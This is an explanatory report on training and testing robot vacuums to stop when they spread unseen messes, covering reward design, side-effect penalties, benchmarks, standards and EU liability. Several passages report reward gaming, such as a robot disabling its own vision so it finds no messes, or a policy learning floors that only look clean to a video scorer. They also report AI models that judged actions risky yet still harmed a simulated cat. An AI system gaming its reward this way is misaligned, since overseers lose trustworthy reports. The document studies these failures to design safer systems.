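Engineers can program a vacuum to halt under certain conditions, but a robot can also learn when to halt. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a program scores the results with a number called the reward. Over many runs, training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The result is a policy, which picks an action for each situation the robot can distinguish.

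*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to show how training can go wrong. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designers can subtract points for broken vases, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage, and a reward that covers one aspect of a room gives the robot no reason to protect the rest.

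"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives an example closer to an unseen mess. A robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it no longer finds any. Even if a vacuum's sensors stay on, spreading an undetected mess won't lower its score if the score counts only the messes it detects.

### Seven properties of side effects

The 2020 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar classifies side effects by seven properties. It cites the case of a robot vacuum spreading pet waste.

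| Property | What it describes | An unseen mess |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the effect is, from mild to safety-critical | Mild for a smear on tiles, dangerous for mercury |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo it | Usually on tiles, not always on carpet |
| Avoidability | Whether the robot can do its task without causing it | Usually, if the robot knows where the mess is |
| Frequency | How often it occurs | Rare in most homes |
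| Stochasticity | Whether the same action always causes it | Driving through soft waste nearly always spreads it |
| Observability | Whether the robot can observe it fully, partly or not at all | Partly at best |
| Exclusivity | Whether it prevents the robot from finishing its task | It usually doesn't |

Training a robot to be cautious depends most on what the robot can observe. No reward can teach it to tell a soiled floor from a clean one if its sensors give the same readings for both. But the person or program scoring the training runs may be able to detect a smear that the robot can't. If the robot's wheels slipped just before the smear appeared, a penalty for the smear can teach it to stop when its wheels slip.

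### Rewards for area covered

Suppose a manufacturer trains a vacuum by rewarding it with one point for each square metre it covers in a 40-square-metre home. After 4 square metres, the vacuum drives into something soft. It gets 4 points if it stops and 40 if it finishes, because smeared tiles count as much as clean ones. Training will therefore teach it to carry on, even when its camera has correctly identified the mess.

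In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) found this behaviour in a simple driving game. A car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward, lost 2 points for each space it drove in a ditch and lost points equal to twice its current speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When the researchers then put obstacles on the road, ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. In training, driving fast on the road had clearly earned more points, and the policies had never been penalised for hitting something there.

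Rewards for real robots can have a similar structure. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a reward for walking at a normal speed, with penalties if the robot or its handler hits a wall, an obstacle or a pedestrian, or leaves the path. These penalties are sensible for a guide dog, but they don't include one for wet floors.

*RoboHarness-RL* (2026) even penalises hesitation. Its robots are run by an AI model that can check whether a task is finished. After a failed check, the model loses reward if it looks at the scene more than four times without moving the robot. The penalty addresses a problem with models that had so far learned only from examples, which often kept looking until they ran out of attempts. But with the penalty, a failed run in which the robot keeps acting can score higher than one in which it waits. This would be the wrong lesson for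 a vacuum beside a suspicious patch, because taking another picture without moving is often its best option.

### Penalties for changing the home

Designers can penalise change in general instead of listing every kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues point out that if the penalty compares the room with its starting state, the robot will resist every change, including those that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing.

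Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by how much an action affects what the robot could still achieve. They call this *attainable utility preservation*. Besides its main task, the robot has a set of side goals, and it learns how well it could pursue each one from any situation. The penalty for taking action a in situation s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) - Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

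Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the robot could still collect on side goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The robot then trains on this reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) - λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the main task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) values.

Suppose a robot knows there is wet paint on a rug. It has two side goals, keeping the rug clean and reaching its dock, and if it does nothing, it can still earn 10 points on each. Driving through the paint would reduce the rug goal to 2 points and leave the dock goal at 10. The penalty is 8 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the robot would lose 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.27 points. If covering the next patch of floor earns 0.1 points, the robot should stay out of the paint.

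If the paint is missing from the robot's model, the robot predicts a clean rug whether it moves or not. Both goals therefore stay at 10, the penalty is zero, and the robot drives through the paint to earn its 0.1 points. The penalty would apply to a mess that left the robot stuck, since the robot could no longer reach the dock, but not to one that only ruined the rug.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. A simulated robot had up to 20 steps to finish a task without causing a side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bumping into a person or disabling its own off switch. The full method produced the best outcome in all five worlds, while ordinary reinforcement learning did so in two. As few as five random side goals were enough, so the designers did not have to guess which side effects people would mind.

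These are impressive results for such a general penalty, and the later thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that it also works in more complex environments. But in the five grid worlds, the robot's model included the crate, the person and the switch. For the penalty to work in a robot vacuum, the vacuum's model would have to include the condition of the floor.

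Doing nothing never adds to this penalty. That is useful because the penalty never discourages a vacuum from halting. But if the vacuum's water tank is leaking, the water would spread whether or not the robot acted during the next step, so the leak adds nothing to the penalty.

### Learning from people's feedback

A robot can also learn from people which effects they dislike. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, treat the task and its side effects as separate goals. The task comes first, but the robot may give up a limited amount of performance, called the *slack*, to reduce side effects. If V* is the best expected result on the task and V is the expected result of another plan, the robot may use that plan if

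V* - V ≤ δ

where δ is the slack. Suppose the fastest way to clean a flat takes 30 minutes. With 10% slack, the robot may take up to 33 minutes, and it chooses the plan with the lowest side-effect penalty within that limit.

| Plan | Time | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a wet mop straight across the rug | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Cross one corner of the rug | 32 minutes | 5 |
| Go all the way round | 34 minutes | 0 |

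The robot crosses the corner of the rug. The method finds the slack the robot would need to avoid the rug completely by forbidding every action with a side effect, planning again and comparing the two times. Here the difference is 4 minutes, or about 13%. In the paper's test problems, the necessary slack was usually at most 15% of the cost of the task.

The robot learns the penalties from feedback. It might ask a person to approve or reject individual actions, or a person might watch it work and correct its mistakes. It then trains a model to predict penalties in situations nobody has commented on, and makes a new plan.

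Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this in simulation, mainly with a robot that had to push a box across a room without dirtying a rug. Corrections required the fewest samples, but someone had to watch the robot continuously. Asking people about random actions greatly reduced the damage after 500 answers, if they rejected mild side effects as well as severe ones. Demonstrations were less reliable because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator had avoided. Few owners would answer 500 questions, so a manufacturer would have to collect most of this feedback before selling the robot.

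The method worked much less well when the robot's records left out the type of surface under the box. Suppose half of its pushes cross the rug, with a penalty of 10, and half cross bare floor, with no penalty. A robot that records only that it was pushing a box learns an average penalty of 5 for every push, so it has no reason to go around the rug. A vacuum has the same problem if its owner reports a smear by the kitchen bin but its sensor readings there matched those from any other tile.

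Halting doesn't fit easily into this method either. A vacuum that halts 5 minutes into a 30-minute job leaves about 83% of the work undone, far more than a 10% slack allows. The average loss over many runs is much lower. If the detector sounds on 5.4% of runs, as in the earlier example, and each halt leaves half the job undone, the average is 2.7%. But the planning method also limits how much the robot can give up in a single decision, so the manufacturer would probably need a separate rule for halting.

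### Feedback without ruined rugs

Training a robot by letting it make messes and then correcting it is expensive. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that instead uses people's feedback on behaviour that hasn't happened. In one test, the method learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe without visiting any of them. The methods it was compared with could use feedback only on states they had visited. They rarely reached unsafe states during training, so they often crashed afterwards. A vacuum manufacturer could similarly show people simulated runs over spilled juice or a sick dog's mess, perhaps in scenes from a generator like AnomalyGen.

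Another way to reduce the burden is to choose the questions carefully. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that first picks the most important situations to ask about, then the most informative type of question, allowing for how much effort each type takes and how likely people are to answer it. In simulation, the robot needed fewer samples to learn. According to *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), yes-or-no ratings are quick and easy to give, but a robot needs more of them because each carries less information. For a vacuum, "Was the floor clean this morning?" is probably about as much as most owners would answer regularly.

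People can change the home instead of teaching the robot. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. The robot shares examples of its usual routes, and a person looks for a small change that would prevent damage, such as moving a table or removing a rug. The best change is the one whose reduction in the side-effect penalty most exceeds the effort or expense of making it.

This suits unseen messes because the robot doesn't have to observe anything. An owner could keep the dog in the kitchen overnight, shut the door and leave that room off the night's route. In the earlier example, where one run in 200 meets a mess and each accident costs $300, a vacuum with no detector causes an average of $1.50 of damage per run. If the shut door prevents nine accidents in ten, it saves $1.35 a night, which seems worth closing a door and vacuuming the kitchen during the day.

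### Pessimistic robots

A different approach is to make the robot cautious about anything unfamiliar. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised learner that keeps many models of how the world might work and updates their probabilities from experience. To choose a plan, it collects models, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

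Suppose a vacuum's models give a 92% chance that a dark patch is a shadow and an 8% chance that it is wet waste. Carrying on is worth 0.9 if the patch is a shadow and 0 if it is waste, while halting is worth 0.3 either way. With β = 0.9, the shadow model is enough by itself, so the robot carries on. With β = 0.95, the robot has to include the waste model too, and it halts because the worst result of carrying on is 0, compared with 0.3 for halting.

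The learner can also hand control to a mentor, such as a person. It does this when it predicts that the mentor would beat its own worst case by at least a randomly chosen margin, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it handing over control falls towards zero.

They also prove that with β close enough to 1, the learner will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one its designers never thought of. The proof uses an imaginary model that matches the real world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Experience can't rule this model out before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner takes it into account and avoids causing the event.

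This guarantee doesn't cover unseen messes, because the theorem defines an event by the learner's own history of actions, observations and rewards. If driving through a film of urine produces the same history as driving over clean tiles, the learner can't treat the urine as something new. The guarantee also ends once an event has happened, so it would not have protected Becca, whose robot hit pet waste at least five times. Cohen and Hutter did no experiments, and their method is practical only with very simple models.

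### Asking for help with unfamiliar images

Mohammedalamen and colleagues built a working system on a similar principle and trained it on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. It earned 1 point for naming a digit correctly and nothing for a wrong answer, but it could also choose an eleventh action that always earned 0.25 points. The researchers thought of this action as asking for help, although the system's only feedback was the points it earned.

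One experiment used 2,000 neural networks, each trained from different random settings to predict the reward for each action. Their predictions were similar for digits and for asking for help, but varied for unfamiliar pictures. Suppose three networks predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 points for calling a picture of a boot a "7". A system that uses the average prediction, 0.53, gives that answer, while one that uses the lowest, 0.1, asks for help instead.

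The most cautious version took 20 networks at a time and prepared for the worst of them. When it considered each picture separately, it asked for help with 89% of clothing pictures, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary system. It also asked for help with 68% of letter pictures, and many of the letters it didn't ask about, such as O and S, resembled digits. When it had to find a single policy for all the clothing pictures together, it asked only 29% of the time, because it prepared for the worst average over the whole set instead of the worst result for each picture.

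In another version of the test, asking for help was worthwhile only when a signal showed that help was available. Without the signal, the cautious systems never asked and chose answers that carried a smaller penalty if wrong. A vacuum would similarly have to learn to stop without sending a question at 3 a.m., when nobody is likely to answer. In the driving game, the more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often.

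None of these systems had a rule about clothing or obstacles on the road, so training can produce caution without a list of dangers. But the networks' outputs differ only on pictures that look unlike the training data. A tile with a clear film of urine on it may look like a clean one, so all 2,000 networks could indicate that it is safe to continue.

### A reward for justified stops

A better reward for the vacuum in the 40-square-metre home would make halting worthwhile when there is a mess. Suppose the vacuum still earns one point per square metre cleaned but loses P points if it carries on through a mess. If it halts after 4 square metres and there is a mess, it also gets credit for the 36 square metres it didn't clean.

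| Action | Floor is clean | Floor is soiled |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 40 | 40 - P |
| Halt | 4 | 40 |

If p is the probability of a mess, halting has the higher expected reward when

p > 36 / (36 + P)

To match the earlier threshold of 0.66%, P has to be 5,400 points. That is 150 times what the robot loses by halting needlessly, the same ratio as $300 to $2. The penalty affects the threshold much more than the credit does. Removing the credit would raise the threshold only to 0.67%. If the robot got the credit but faced no penalty, halting could at best be as good as carrying on.

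The credit may still help the robot learn. *RLVP* (2026), which studies training with penalties for breaking rules, recommends combining each penalty with a credit for doing the right thing. When the researchers removed the credit, learning became slower and less stable. But the credit shouldn't be much larger than the points the vacuum gives up by halting. With a credit of 100 points, the vacuum would earn 104 for finding a mess and halting but only 40 for a clean run, so it could learn to go looking for messes.

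A large penalty is not always enough, either. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot had to avoid pillars while some information was hidden from it. Making the collision penalty 25 or 50 times larger only partly and unreliably widened the gap the robot left around the pillars. Adding a reward term based on the robot's position near the pillars produced a safety margin in every training run. The vacuum could similarly lose 150 points for each square metre it smears, instead of 5,400 at once. It would then also learn that stopping late is better than not stopping.

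The program that calculates the reward has to know where the mess is. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) describes a household simulator that could provide this information. Every object starts with 100 health points and loses some when the robot hits, crushes, overheats or wets it. For liquids, the simulator counts the particles touching each part of an object and deducts points once the count passes a limit. When Balaji and colleagues used these damage scores in reinforcement learning, the robots caused less damage.

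The simulator records damage whether or not the robot's sensors detect it. A simulated rug could lose health as a vacuum spread juice across it, and the vacuum could learn which sensor readings tend to come before such losses. For this to work in real homes, the simulator would have to model realistically how waste sticks to tyres and wheels slip on it, which is probably harder than simulating a knock or a fall.

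Having an AI model score videos of the runs would be easier, but *CriticHack* (2026) shows the danger. A robot had to open a particular drawer. Training it with one such model's scores raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points, but the rate of failures from handling the wrong object also rose by about 11 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success, success rose by about 14 points and these failures barely changed. A vacuum rewarded by a video model could similarly learn to leave floors that look clean on video but are still dirty.

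### Does caution make a robot useless?

Careless training can produce a robot vacuum that avoids smearing messes by never leaving its dock. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the simulated robot never reached its goal when λ, the scale of the penalty, was above 1. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the run, and the robot lost λ points because it could no longer pursue any of its side goals. Finishing was therefore worth 1 - λ points. With λ = 0.67, the robot still gained 0.33 points by finishing, but with λ above 1 it did better by not finishing.

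*RLVP* calls this the "inaction trap". When the researchers trained a system with penalties alone, its success rate fell to zero in every training run. The system succeeded often and broke almost no rules when they added a reward for finishing the task, credits for following the rules, examples of good behaviour and gradual adjustments during training. *RLVP* also advises designers to penalise harmful actions but never inaction. The proposed reward for the vacuum follows this advice, since a needless halt earns fewer points but incurs no penalty.

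Extreme pessimism can also backfire. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst case did more harm than good. A manufacturer would therefore have to test several levels of caution instead of choosing the highest.

The digit experiment is the most encouraging evidence that a system can be cautious without becoming useless. The most cautious version asked for help with only 2% of ordinary digits, and all the versions identified between 96% and 99% of ordinary digits correctly. But this required plenty of ordinary data. When the system had only 1% of the training pictures, preparing for the worst no longer made it more likely to ask for help with unfamiliar pictures.

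However, a rate of 2% is low for a system that makes one decision per picture but far too high for a vacuum that makes one every second, since it would cause about 72 needless halts in an hour of cleaning. A vacuum trained this way would still need something like the cumulative sum test, so that it halts only after several suspicious readings in a short time.

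## How can stopping be tested before robots are sold?

A vacuum trained in a simulator to stop when its wheels slip may still drive through yoghurt on a real rug. The manufacturer can check by putting yoghurt on a rug and running the vacuum into it. Reviewers already run robots at fake pet waste, but they mostly record whether the robot avoids it, whereas a test of stopping has to start when the robot touches the mess. RTINGS also marks a robot down for requesting help.

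### What to measure

| Measure | How testers take it |
|---|---|
| Floor area soiled after first contact | Overhead photographs before and after the run |
| Time from contact to halt | Video, until the wheels, brushes, suction and mop have all stopped |
| Needless stops per 100 runs on a clean floor | A count, in a room with ordinary household obstacles |
| Whether the robot drives through the mess on its way home | Video, continuing for half an hour after the robot stops |

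The soiled area is the measure closest to what the owner has to clean up. At 0.3 metres a second, a robot that halts four seconds after contact travels 1.2 metres. If only its two tyres are dirty, each 2 cm wide, it soils about 0.05 square metres. If it drags a wet mop 30 cm wide, it soils 0.36 square metres, over seven times as much, with the same reaction time.

Some robots won't halt at all, and then the average time to halt depends mainly on how long the cleaning job lasts. A better measure is the share of runs in which the robot halts within, say, ten seconds. Testers should also put the mess near the start of the route, because a robot that meets it in the last minute has little floor left to dirty.

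The test needs to count needless stops, because otherwise a robot that halts every few metres could score best. The test room needs rug tassels, door thresholds, chair legs and a dark rug, because a robot would make fewer needless stops in an empty tiled room than in a home.

The half-hour wait is meant to catch robots that stop correctly but later start moving again. A robot might time out and drive to its dock on dirty wheels, which testers would miss if they had already picked it up.

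### A workable protocol

Testers can use dyed gel for soft waste, coloured water for drinks and urine, and cornflour for fine powders such as printer toner. Because dye makes water easier for a camera to see, some of the water should be clear, with a tracer that glows under the testers' ultraviolet lamp. If the robot has its own ultraviolet lamp, testers could use plain water and find the trail with absorbent paper.

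The laboratory should keep some of the test substances secret from the manufacturer until the tests are over. Otherwise a robot might do well only because the standard fake resembles the clay models in its training pictures. The laboratory could mix porridge with cocoa, or hair gel with sand, use each recipe for one round of tests, then publish it and invent another. If a robot stops for the published substances but not the secret ones, its maker has probably only taught it to recognise more kinds of mess.

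Steering around the gel is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the robot would stop after touching it. Some runs therefore need to guarantee contact. A tube in the floor could push gel up under the robot as it passes, which also avoids picking the robot up and setting off its lift sensors.

The robot should first make about 20 ordinary runs in the room, because some detectors compare each run with earlier ones. Half the test runs should be in the dark, and half on carpet. Testers should place the mess at random and mix runs with a mess among runs on a clean floor. After each soiled run, they need to fit clean brushes, tyres and mops so that the robot starts the next run clean.

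Testers can't rely on the robot's own app as evidence. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots run by general AI models, recommends an independent check that never relies on the system's own report of success. Using another AI model for the check is also risky. In one study the survey cites, a language model failed on nearly 83% of unsafe runs, either labeling them safe or picking out the wrong step. Software can measure the stained area in the photographs, but a person should inspect a sample of the floors.

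### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a robot fails to halt with probability p each time it touches a mess, and the runs are independent. The chance that it halts in all n runs is (1 - p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
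|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Three perfect runs prove very little, because a robot that fails 63% of the time still passes three runs in a row in about one test out of twenty. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 runs without a failure. If the robot fails once, they need 473 runs in total.

At 20 minutes a run, including cleaning up, 300 runs take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks in one room. A manufacturer can easily do that. A review site that tests dozens of robots probably can't, but it can still identify bad robots with fewer runs, since one that misses half of all messes has an 88% chance of failing at least once in three runs.

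A 1% limit may also be too strict for a first standard. Twenty-nine perfect runs are enough to show that a robot halts at least 90% of the time, but a robot that misses only 2% of messes would pass that test 56% of the time. If testers make 100 runs and allow up to four misses, the same robot passes 95% of the time, while one that misses 10% passes about 2% of the time.

These limits apply only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Three substances, two kinds of floor and two levels of light make 12 combinations, so 300 runs give 25 of each. Even if the robot never fails, its failure rate for one combination, such as clear water on tiles in the dark, could still be as high as 11%. A software update can also invalidate the old results, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* advises testing a robot's safety again after its AI model changes.

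Measuring how often a robot stops needlessly takes a similar number of runs. If a robot stops needlessly in 15 of 300 runs on a clean floor, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. An owner who runs the robot every night could therefore see from about 11 to 29 needless stops a year.

### Lawnmowers and hedgehogs

Robot lawnmowers have a similar problem with hedgehogs, which are small and active at night, and tend to curl up instead of running away. In 2021, the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues published tests in which they let 18 models of mower run into dead hedgehogs. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young ones weighing under 200 grams. Some models caused severe injuries, while others did no damage.

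In further tests published in 2024, Rasmussen's team used 19 mower models. All but one again detected the carcasses only by touching them. Smaller hedgehogs were more likely to be injured, and height mattered most. The technical features the team compared did not predict which mowers would injure a hedgehog, so a buyer couldn't have picked a safe one from the specifications. The team used the results to design a standard safety test and has also developed hedgehog dummies so that laboratories can test mowers without carcasses.

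The results were the same whether the carcasses were frozen or thawed, which suggests that a fairly stiff dummy can stand in for a soft animal. A stiff dummy probably won't work for pet waste, because it may roll aside where real waste would smear. A vacuum test also has to continue after the collision, since most of the damage comes later.

### Benchmarks for AI agents

A general-purpose robot does too many chores for anyone to test them all with gel, so researchers begin in simulators. Most household safety benchmarks measure whether an AI model refuses a dangerous task or completes an ordinary one safely.

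*SafeAgentBench* (2024) mainly tests whether an agent refuses dangerous instructions, which it can do before it moves. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents rejected very few of these instructions. In *IS-Bench* (2025), the agent's own actions create new risks during chores. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that some of the safety conditions in *IS-Bench* apply before every action and others only at the end. This difference matters for messes because a robot could spread something and still leave the room looking tidy.

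*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) includes hygiene. In one task, the agent has to microwave a slice of potato when one plate is dirty, another is metal and one of the potatoes has gone off. But the agent receives a text description of which objects are dirty, so it never has to discover a mess.

Watching a robot work is a better test of whether it will stop than asking it about hazards. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let AI models control a simulated robot arm. When asked whether it would be risky to close a microwave with a cat in the way, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that it would. But when it controlled the arm, it closed the door and hit the cat. Ten of the twelve models that processed images and text judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused more than 70% of them when they had to act. The researchers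 dropped hygiene from their benchmark, LBJ-Bench, because the simulator can't show dirt on a surface, but the results still matter for cleaning robots.

The models were also more careful around living things. In harmful runs, they overlooked the hazard 15% to 17% of the time when a baby or a kitten was involved, and 70% of the time when no living being was at risk. A model might well overlook a hazard to a rug just as often.

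Every hazard in LBJ-Bench is present from the start, and 88% of the safe refusals came before the arm moved. A run counts as harmful even if the model stops immediately after causing harm. That scoring makes sense when the harm is an injured cat, but a vacuum that stops after smearing a mess for two metres still keeps it out of most of the house.

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a robot can stop midway. Its simulated robot responds to alerts in a house where hazards keep developing. In one task, a pan of oil catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm sounds unless the robot turns off the stove. In another, the same alarm comes from a faulty sensor. The robot can look through a camera before acting, but this takes time.

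Here the models intervened too readily. More than twice as many failed runs involved a forbidden intervention as a missed one, and several models turned off the stove or the water before looking at a single image. This is almost the opposite of what happened in LBJ-Bench, possibly because LBJ-Bench begins with an instruction to do something, whereas these tasks often begin with an alarm. A robot that is both told to clean and warned about an odd reading could stop needlessly or fail to stop when it should, so a test needs to count both errors.

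For Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) generated short videos from hospital injury reports and asked models for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. Testers could ask the same question about a vacuum approaching a puddle, but the existing videos are about injuries to people, and the model only watches them and doesn't have to stop a robot.

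| Benchmark | Tasks | Best published result | Does a hazard appear midway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 750, of which 450 are hazardous | 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions rejected | Mostly no |
| IS-Bench | 161 scenarios with 388 risks | Under 40% completed safely | Yes, through the agent's own actions |
| CAPSafe | 243 chores, with about five hazards each during the work | 78% completed safely | Yes, but the text describes the dangerous objects in advance |
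| LBJ-Bench | 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones | 72% of hazardous runs safely refused | No |
| HomeLoop | 20 tasks, including fires, leaks and falls | Overall score of 61.9% | Yes, and it can get worse while the robot decides |
| ASIMOV-2.0 videos | 287 clips | Within half a second of the right moment in 56% | Yes, but the model doesn't control a robot |

The scores aren't comparable with one another, and those for SafeAgentBench, IS-Bench and ASIMOV-2.0 come from models that are now well out of date.

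None of these benchmarks scores whether a robot stops its own chore because it has started to spread a mess. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* finds a similar gap across the field. The field lacks tests with faults introduced at set times or with sudden disturbances, and it lacks measurements of how long a real robot takes to respond to an event.

A newer Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, may fill part of that gap. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's movement software and asks for human help when uncertain, but gives no scores. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say the company's new robot model uses live video to catch failures such as spills during a job. On tests of finding the exact frame where something important happens, such as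 when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by about one second on average. A one-second delay would add only 0.3 metres to a vacuum's smear, provided the camera could see the mess.

Simulators often pause while the model processes its input, which hides the effect of slow decisions. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for robots moving through city streets, can keep the simulation running during that time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that on a set of hard routes, the share of trips completed safely fell from 19.8% with pauses to 0.7% without them. If a vacuum keeps driving while a large model spends five seconds analysing a picture of the floor, it spreads the mess another 1.5 metres. The vacuum should stop before the analysis begins, and the test should run in real time to check that it does.

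### What product standards cover

The main standard for comparing robot vacuums is IEC/ASTM 62885-7, which describes how to measure their dry-cleaning performance. According to IEC (2022), the international standards body, it is "neither concerned with safety requirements nor with performance requirements", so it gives laboratories a common method but no pass mark. A test of whether robots spread messes would fit naturally in this standard, which is already under revision. BSI, the British standards body, lists a new draft from February in *BS EN IEC/ASTM 62885-7 Surface cleaning appliances* (2026).

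The safety standards are mostly about harm to people. IEC 60335-2-2, which applies to vacuum cleaners, covers dangers such as electric shock, overheating and moving parts. UL 3300, an American standard for consumer and service robots, covers similar dangers.

ISO 13482 is the closest thing to a standard for robot helpers. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots and focuses on people, though it also applies to pets and property where appropriate. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in general and bases its requirements on physical contact between people and robots. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 but had not published the standard by mid-2026.

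None of these four standards seems to include a test of whether a robot stops spreading a mess, so a vacuum could meet all the safety requirements that apply to it and still spread dog waste through a house.

### Who pays for the carpet?

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no period of overlap, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The regulation aims to protect people and, where appropriate, pets and property. But it excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, probably including most robot vacuums with Wi-Fi. It is less clear whether a humanoid that does the laundry counts as a household appliance.

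The new Product Liability Directive matters more to someone with a ruined carpet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, people can claim compensation for damage to any property except the defective product itself and property used only for work. The owner doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The old rules allow claims for property damage only above €500, so they would not cover a €300 bill for carpet cleaning. The new directive has no such threshold. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that products supplied before the new directive applies stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. A vacuum that its maker supplied to a European shop in November 2026 would therefore normally stay under the old rules, even if nobody buys it until spring.

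The new directive can cover damage by a robot that kept going through a mess, but only if the robot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer could argue that smearing dog waste is a failure of cleaning, not of safety, and that its manual told owners to keep the robot away from waste. An owner could reply that the manufacturer had advertised that the robot would avoid it. No court has yet applied the directive, so it is hard to predict who would win. The owner would have a stronger case if the robot had detected a problem and kept going, or had spread a poisonous substance.

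According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, owners still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could include the robot's record of the run. A manufacturer can't use its terms and conditions to escape this liability. iRobot's European promise excludes damaged carpets, but that exclusion limits only what iRobot offers voluntarily.

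Suppliers of software and AI systems can be liable too, which may matter for home robots that use another company's model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) bars customers from safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which could rule out much housework if read strictly.

A published stopping test would give courts something to compare a robot with. If it showed that most vacuums on sale stopped within ten seconds of touching soft waste, the owner of one that carried on for an hour could argue much more convincingly that it was defective.
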